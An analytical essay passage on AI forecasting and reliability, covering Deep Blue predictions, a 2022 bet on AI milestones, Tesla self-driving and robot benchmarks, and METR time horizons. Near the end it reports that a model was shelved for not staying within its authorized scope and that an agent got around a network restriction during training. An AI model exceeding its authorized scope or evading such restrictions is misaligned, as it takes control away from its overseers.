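Hofstadter also speculated that any program able to beat everyone at chess would have general intelligence, and might turn down a game because it was bored with chess and preferred to talk about poetry. Davis, in *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach*, calls this prediction "thoroughly disproved". He was writing after Deep Blue's 1996 match, which Kasparov won, a year before Deep Blue beat him. But Davis was right that Deep Blue had no general intelligence, since it chose extraordinarily good moves but couldn't answer the question "What is checkmate?"

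Hofstadter was misled by his belief about what chess requires, not by his law, which in 1979 implied that a champion program was more than ten years away. It took 18 years. He thought champion-level chess needed general intelligence, so it couldn't arrive before general intelligence did, however fast computers got. "My God, I used to think chess required thought," he told a reporter in 1996. Simon had also been wrong about method, but in the other direction. He had expected programs to win by searching selectively, as people do, and later said he hadn't understood how much brute-force calculation would matter. Extending a forecast to allow for delays would not have corrected either belief.

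The law's weakness is that it doesn't specify when to stop applying it. In *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?*, Drew McDermott (1997) recounts telling students in his introductory AI course, after Kasparov's win in 1996, that computers wouldn't challenge the best humans for many years. Fifteen months later he had to admit that he was wrong. Davis had looked at the same match and, reasoning from how the program worked, guessed that a little more speed, some fine-tuning and one or two clever search tricks might be enough. Deep Blue had already beaten Kasparov in the opening game.

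Those 15 months were about 3 percent of the 40 years since Simon's forecast, far less than the share of time that the last tenth of a project takes under Cargill's rule. One reason may be that winning a chess match requires little reliability. A program can lose games and still win the match by scoring more than half the points, so Deep Blue's engineers didn't need to make it more reliable once it was slightly better than Kasparov.

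### A bet against short timelines

In April 2022, a forum post put the chance that AI would become extremely dangerous within three to seven years at more than 30 percent. Barnett and Besiroglu, in *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, called this strongly overstated and offered to bet up to $1,000 against it. They listed seven milestones and bet at even odds that no more than one would happen by the start of 2026. They also offered a version that ran until 2030, in which the other side had to risk $3 for every $1 Barnett and Besiroglu risked.

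Barnett later went through the list and criticized almost every item.

| Milestone | Threshold | Barnett's view in hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU, multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects | Over 80% in every subject | Guessing scores 25%, and the trend pointed above 90% within a few years |
| A single training run | $1 billion of hardware, or 10^30 calculations | The trend in computing power would reach it if it continued for another 3.5 years |
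| MATH, competition mathematics | Over 90%, without a calculator | About 80% of the problems need only routine methods |
| APPS, competition programming | Over 80% at the first attempt | Incorrect programs could pass the tests |
| International Mathematical Olympiad | A gold medal | Probably easier than he had believed |
| A robot that loads and unloads a dishwasher | Errors in under 1% of runs, at close to human speed | Still a good prediction |
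| Tesla's Full Self-Driving | Under one major mistake per 100,000 miles | Most people drive much farther than that in a lifetime |

Two people took the bet. Barnett conceded on March 16, 2023, less than a year later, and Besiroglu on December 23. Neither had clearly lost when he conceded. OpenAI's GPT-4 averaged 86.4 percent on MMLU, for instance, but Barnett doubted it had passed 80 percent in all 57 subjects. He conceded because he expected to lose and thought winning on a technicality wouldn't be interesting.

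The ninety-ninety rule seems to have played no part in this. Barnett said that they had offered a bet, not an argument, and he mostly attributed the mistake to a lack of research. They hadn't extended existing trends or looked closely at the tests. The record on MATH had been 6.9 percent, which made 90 percent look further off than it was. That score was artificially low because it came from a version of GPT-2, and nobody had trained a larger model for the test.

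The bet was also harder to win than it looks. If each milestone had an independent 20 percent chance of happening in time, the chance of no more than one was

0.8⁷ + 7 × 0.2 × 0.8⁶ = 58 percent.

If each milestone had a 30 percent chance, Barnett and Besiroglu's chance of winning the bet was only 33 percent. To have an even chance, they needed the milestones to average no more than about 23 percent. Correlation between the milestones would have helped them, since it makes it more likely that none happens. Kahneman and Tversky's planners are too optimistic because any one of many mishaps can delay a plan. A skeptic who bets against a long list of achievements can make the same error in reverse, by forgetting how many chances there are for something to go well.

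After losing the bet, Barnett expected AI to do well on tests sooner, but he still thought it would take decades to transform human life. Over two years, his median date for AI that scores very highly on college exams moved from about 2030 to 2025. His median for AI that radically transforms human life moved from about 2070 to 2047. He didn't move it any earlier because he still expected regulation, war and other setbacks to cause delays. He had said at the time of the bet that there was a huge gap between doing well on a few benchmarks and reshaping the economy, and he could concede the bet without giving up that view.

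### The dishwasher and the Tesla

A reader who later returned to the bet counted the test and mathematics milestones as passed and the two physical ones as still standing.

The closest attempt at the dishwasher task is by Figure, a company that makes humanoid robots. *US's Figure AI humanoid robot completes longest fully autonomous task* (Ngo, 2026) describes a four-minute video, released on January 27, 2026, in which Figure's robot emptied a dishwasher, put the dishes away, reloaded the machine and started it. The robot performed 61 actions in a row without help. But there are no data on how often it fails, according to The Decoder's *Figure AI shows robot that really puts its hip into dishwasher duty*, and the bet's terms exclude videos without malfunction rates.

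That exclusion is sensible. If each of the 61 actions succeeds 99 percent of the time, the robot gets through the whole sequence on 0.99⁶¹ = 54 percent of attempts, so one clean video is easy to get. To finish 99 percent of sequences without a failed action, it has to fail on only about one action in 6,100. (The bet is somewhat more lenient, since it counts only errors that could break a dish.)

Figure's robot falls short in other ways too. Rivière and Denain report that it handles only larger items, not forks and knives, and works roughly 40 percent slower than a person, but the bet allows at most 20 percent more time. Figure also hasn't shown it in an unfamiliar kitchen. Robots in general do much worse at housework, failing roughly 88 percent of household tasks according to Stanford's AI Index (cited in Ticong, 2026, *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate*).

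Volunteers who use Tesla's Full Self-Driving record what they call critical disengagements, when they have to take over to prevent something serious. Fortune (2025) put the rate at one per roughly 340 miles in July of that year. *The Tracker Shows a Collapse*, Roth's personal blog post analyzing the volunteers' data, puts it at one per about 1,950 miles by June 2026.

| Version of Full Self-Driving | Miles per critical disengagement | Nines gained since the row above |
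|---|---|---|
| 10.12.2 | 128 | – |
| 11.4.4 | 208 | 0.21 |
| 12.6.4 | 209 | 0.00 |
| 13.2.9 | 395 | 0.28 |
| 14.2.2.5 | 1,051 | 0.43 |
| All of version 14, June 2026 | 1,950 | 0.27 |

The bet requires 100,000 miles, which is 51 times Tesla's 1,950 miles, or 1.7 nines more. Roth fits a trend in which the distance doubles every 0.97 years. At that rate, a nine takes 39 months and Tesla would reach 100,000 miles around the end of 2031. Using only the change from 340 to 1,950 miles in 11 months gives 14.5 months per nine and a date of mid-2028. Karpathy's 20 to 30 months per nine falls between these estimates, mostly because the data constrain the answer so little. Roth's 90 percent range spans a factor of about 100 by 2032.

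When version 14.1 came out, the volunteers' figure jumped to 9,300 city miles, about one nine short of the target. That figure came from a handful of early users whose drives had unusually few problems, and it fell back to between 1,500 and 2,000 as more people drove the new version. Roth argues that the software hadn't got worse. A single critical disengagement early in a version's life can halve the average, so a new release's first results are weak evidence for a forecast.

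Tesla released version 15 in November 2026, aiming to cut critical interventions 25-fold, according to Teslarati's *Tesla removed the most annoying part of Full Self-Driving* (2026). A full 25-fold cut would raise the distance between critical interventions from 1,950 miles to 48,750, about half of what the bet requires. Teslarati also reports that many owners labeled every takeover "Critical" because they were irritated by a menu for reporting why they had taken over, so Tesla's internal count may be too high.

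Tesla's published figures look far better, partly because they leave out mistakes that a driver corrected in time, which the bet counts. Tesla Mag's *Une collision grave tous les 9,7 millions de km* reports 6.0 million miles per major collision with the system engaged. On these numbers, drivers make about 3,100 critical interventions for each major collision. The ratio is rough because it compares volunteers' interventions with the whole fleet's collisions.

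A better candidate is Tesla's claim, in July 2026, that its robotaxis had driven more than 380,000 miles with nobody supervising and "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*). If those cars made one major mistake per 100,000 miles, the chance of none in 380,000 would be about 2 percent. So if "notable incident" means the same as the bet's "major mistake", the cars were probably good enough where they were driving. But the bet's definition includes gross traffic violations and failures to reach the destination, which Tesla's may not cover. The bet also requires cars that can go anywhere in the US in any normal weather. By December, Tesla was claiming 10 million autonomous miles, but Kothari, in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*, couldn't establish whether this included supervised driving.

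Unlike the others, the two remaining milestones are physical, and they also require a more reliable system. A score of 80 or 90 percent was enough on the written tests, and one gold medal was enough at the Olympiad, but the robot has to succeed 99 percent of the time and the Tesla has to go 100,000 miles. Only a reliable robot, or an unreliable program that nobody could improve, would show which difference accounts for the delay.

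### The last few percent of a benchmark

Like Barnett and Besiroglu, many other forecasters underestimated test scores. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research...* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs a panel of experts, says recent results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress on benchmarks. Most people on such a panel are forecasting other people's work, as were the observers in Buehler's experiment, who were also too pessimistic. Adding 80 percent to the time the panel expects progress to take would make its forecasts less accurate.

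The failure rate on a benchmark is 100 percent minus the score, so benchmarks are a quick way to check whether each additional nine of reliability takes the same time. ARC-AGI-2 is a set of visual puzzles in which the solver must infer a rule from a few examples.

| Date | Best score | Failure rate | Months per nine since the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | 3.0% | 97.0% | – |
| February 2026 | 84.6% | 15.4% | 11 |
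| September 2026 | 95.0% | 5.0% | 14 |

In the nine months from May to February, the failure rate fell by a factor of 6.3 (0.8 nines), or about 11 months per nine. Over the next seven months, it fell by a factor of 3.1 (0.49 nines), or about 14 months per nine.

Using only the first two scores, a straight line rising 9 points a month gives a perfect score by April 2026, which was too optimistic. The march of nines did well here. Assuming that each nine takes the same time gives 96.3 percent in September, close to the actual 95.0. If the later pace continues, the score should reach 99 percent in about July 2027.

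I wouldn't read much into the increase from 11 months to 14. The 95.0 percent is OpenAI's own figure, and the later pace would be 12 months per nine if the true score were one point higher, or 17 if it were one point lower. The best scores also come from different models, which may have cost very different amounts to run. Companies can also aim at a well-known test, so a model may be less reliable in use than on the test.

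Progress on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, did not visibly slow near the end. The best score was about 5 percent when Epoch AI launched it in July 2025. In September 2026, OpenAI's flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, scored 97.6 percent and then solved the last problem that no AI had solved, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). The failure rate fell from 95 to 2.4 percent in 14 months, or under nine months for each tenfold reduction, and Epoch declared the test saturated.

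Part of the explanation is that the test is small. It has 43 problems, so the lowest failure rate it can show above zero is 2.3 percent, which is too coarse to measure 99 percent reliability. People who use a product daily keep giving it new problems, including ones rarer than any of those 43. Solving a problem once is also an easier criterion than solving it every time. The two scores also come from different versions of the test, because Epoch published a corrected set in June 2026 after finding errors in 42 percent of all FrontierMath problems.

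Errors in a benchmark can make AI progress look slow near the end even when the AI isn't at fault. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether models can fix real software bugs. OpenAI examined the 138 problems that models often failed, 27.6 percent of the set, and found that at least 59.4 percent of them had tests that reject correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or 16 percent of the benchmark. If those tests rejected every correct solution, a flawless programmer would score about 84 percent.

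When scores leveled off in the 80s, many of the remaining problems were impossible to pass honestly. A forecaster who didn't know this might have taken the plateau for the last stretch that the ninety-ninety rule describes and concluded that the remaining bugs were very hard. The audit also found that models had seen some of the problems during training, which would push scores up, so the benchmark was a poor guide in both directions. Forecasters need to know how many of the remaining failures are real before treating a plateau as evidence of hard cases.

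### From half of attempts to 99 in 100

Companies that want to hand work to AI agents need to know when the agents will do a given task nearly every time. METR's time horizons usually describe success at half of attempts, so forecasters have to extrapolate from 50% success to near-certain success, and the result depends heavily on the curve they choose.

In Ord's model, where the risk of failure is constant throughout a task, the horizon must double 6.1 times for the success rate on the same task to rise from 50 to 99 percent. Recent estimates of the doubling time are around four months, so this would take about two years.

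METR itself fits a different curve, the logistic. If *h* is the 50 percent horizon and *t* the length of the task, the odds of success are

*p*/(1 − *p*) = (*h*/*t*)^*b*,

where *b* measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. METR's original figures for Claude Opus 4.5 were 289 minutes at 50 percent and 27 minutes at 80 percent. Odds of 80 to 20 are 4, so (289/27)^*b* = 4 and *b* is 0.58. That is a shallow curve. For 99 percent the odds are 99, and the horizon has to grow about 2,600-fold, which takes 11.3 doublings.

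| Success rate on a task the agent now completes half the time | Doublings with constant risk | Time at four months each | Doublings on Opus 4.5's curve | Time at four months each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1.6 | 7 months | 3.4 | 14 months |
| 90% | 2.7 | 11 months | 5.4 | 22 months |
| 99% | 6.1 | 24 months | 11.3 | 45 months |
| 99.9% | 9.4 | 38 months | 17.0 | 68 months |

Both columns assume that horizons keep doubling every four months. If they double every seven months instead, the pace METR measured in early 2025, reaching 99 percent reliability takes 43 months with constant risk and 79 months on the logistic curve.

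If the risk of failure is constant, an agent would need a 50 percent horizon of 332 hours to complete a 289-minute task 99 percent of the time. On Opus 4.5's curve, it would need about 12,500 hours, or six years of full-time work. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so the forecaster is extrapolating to 21 times that limit in the first case and about 780 times in the second.

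The curves also give different estimates of how long a task Opus 4.5 itself could complete with 99 percent reliability. With constant risk, the limit is a task that takes a person about four minutes. On the logistic curve, it is seven seconds, which seems far too pessimistic for a system that could do five-hour tasks half the time. But the constant-risk model already looks too optimistic at 80 percent reliability, where it implies a horizon of 93 minutes, more than three times METR's 27.

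The curve may be this shallow because some short tasks are very hard for AI and some long ones are easy. An agent may then fail the same few tasks every time and do the rest almost perfectly. This is where Zhao's distinction between a single task and a mix of tasks matters. If a company wants only one kind of report, an agent could reach 99 percent success on it years before the logistic curve predicts, or not for a long time if those reports are among the hard tasks.

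Both curves are hard to reconcile with the small gains in reliability that *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* found over 24 months. If an agent's time horizon doubles every four months and its risk of failure is constant throughout a task, its success rate on a fixed task would rise from 50 percent to nearly 99 percent in that time. The comparison isn't exact, because horizons doubled more slowly for part of the period and the paper measures more than success. Still, a forecaster who converts horizons into nines of reliability should explain why the paper didn't find gains that large.

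### What became of the schedules

OpenAI set two targets at the same time, an automated AI "research intern" by September 2026 and an automated AI researcher by March 2028. On September 6, 2026, it announced in *Research acceleration* that it had reached the first target by its own measurements. The ninety-ninety rule would have added about nine months to the 11 that OpenAI had allowed, moving the date to the middle of 2027.

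OpenAI met its date by its own criterion, which was a system that does well-defined research tasks of a few days under human direction. Allowing human direction makes that much easier to achieve. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026), people still had to intervene in more than half of the successful agent tasks that took four to eight hours. Even among its successes, then, the system was well short of one nine (90%) without help. If the criterion had been nine tasks in ten without help, OpenAI would have missed its date. The announcement counts against the claim that schedules are always too short, but it has almost no bearing on the claim about reliability.

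Karpathy's forecast of October 2025 was also about an agent that works like an intern. He called the period ahead the "decade of agents" to correct talk of 2025 as the year of agents. OpenAI's announcement 11 months later doesn't show that he expected too long a delay, because he had in mind an intern who doesn't need help with most jobs, and his ten years don't end until 2035.

Karpathy's doubts about coding agents were more specific. He had just written nanochat, a minimal ChatGPT clone of about 8,000 lines, and found AI of little help beyond autocomplete. Where he had deliberately done things in an unusual way, the models kept trying to restore the standard method. The blogger thezvi had noticed the same fault, but wrote in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy* that a decade "seems like an eternity". He suggested that 2026 might be the proper year of the agent, with a bigger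 effect each year after. If Karpathy meant agents that can do essentially any job, thezvi found the forecast slow but less unreasonable.

Karpathy and Thezvi disagree mainly about whether progress speeds up. Karpathy expects AI to need improvements in many areas at once, at about the rate of the past decade. Thezvi replies that spending has grown enormously and AI already helps with AI research, so the years from 2025 to 2035 shouldn't resemble those from 2015 to 2025. He also doubts that every area has to improve, since developers can often make up for a weakness in one area by putting more resources into others. This last point is persuasive for average performance but weaker for reliability, because the remaining failures may come from the neglected area.

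A reliability problem can upset a release date, as it did for GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI's next model after Astra. OpenAI had planned to release it publicly in October 2026. On September 28, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the release because the model didn't reliably stay within the scope it was authorized to work in. A few days earlier, OpenAI had said it would pause most training and tool use of its most capable models after an agent got around a network restriction during training. It said it would resume training only once it was confident in additional safeguards.

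Nobody can compute an overrun for GPT-6.1 Astra until it comes out, but the cause of the delay is the one roboticists warn about. The model was capable enough for OpenAI to schedule a launch, yet it did not behave dependably in a situation where a failure could do harm outside the company. A forecaster who extrapolated capability scores would have had no reason to expect the delay.

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, is easier to score because it attaches dates to a long series of events. Progress has so far run at about 70 to 90 percent of the scenario's pace. At that rate, events take 11 to 43 percent longer than predicted (1/0.9 to 1/0.7 times as long). The 80 percent overrun in the ninety-ninety rule would correspond to a pace of about 56 percent.

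An event that the scenario places in December 2027, 32 months after publication, would then happen between about April 2028 and February 2029. Under the ninety-ninety rule, it would happen in January 2030. So Kokotajlo and his colleagues were too early, as the outside view would suggest for a forecast that reads like a plan. But their error was smaller than the rule predicts, and less than half that of the worst software projects.

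But that pace comes from the part of the scenario that is easier to forecast. In the later part, AI does more and more of the research, and each step speeds up the next. If AI speeds up research as much as the scenario assumes, the delay so far will mostly push the later dates back by some months. If the speedup is much smaller, the later steps will fall further and further behind schedule, and an overrun measured over the first 18 months will underestimate the eventual delay.
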